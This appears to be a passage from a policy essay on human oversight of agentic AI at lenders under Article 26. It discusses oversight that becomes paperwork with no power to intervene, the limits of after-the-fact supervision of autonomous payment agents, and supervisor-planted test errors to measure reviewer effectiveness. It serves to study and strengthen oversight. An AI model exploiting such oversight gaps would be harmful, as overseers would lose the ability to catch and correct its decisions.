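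Changing versions less often is usually better. A lender that skips most of the vendor's releases and adopts two a year keeps its original oversight plan within budget. It may have to pay for longer support of old versions, and it should still install urgent security fixes immediately and retest afterwards.

### Duties that turn into paperwork

Strict rules can lead to record-keeping without real oversight. A lender could meet much of Article 26 on paper by naming an overseer, sending that person on a course and storing the logs. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no real ability to do it. They define intervention as requiring both the understanding to recognise a problem and the power to act on it. An overseer who has 50,000 decisions to watch and no authority to suspend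 the agent lacks both.

In a poll by Aldridge and Krawciw, 88% of the finance professionals who responded reported having no working governance framework for agentic AI. The poll was an informal one on LinkedIn, and people chose whether to take part, so the figure is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

Reed and colleagues raise a different objection, that supervision after the event becomes ineffective when AI acts on its own. This is convincing for an agent that makes payments or trades, where the loss may be permanent before anyone reads a log. It is less convincing for hardship requests, because a lender can usually still reverse a wrong refusal it finds within three months, though often not one it finds after eight years.

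Oversight can turn into paperwork, which is a good reason to measure results. A lender can write a policy whenever an examiner asks for one, but a document is less likely to satisfy an examiner who asks how many planted errors the reviewers caught last quarter and what the lender did about the ones they missed. A lender could cheat by planting errors that anyone would notice, so a supervisor might write ten of the 50 cases itself and send them in sealed form. This would take the supervisor about ten hours per lender each quarter, and it could use the same ten cases to compare every lender it supervises.
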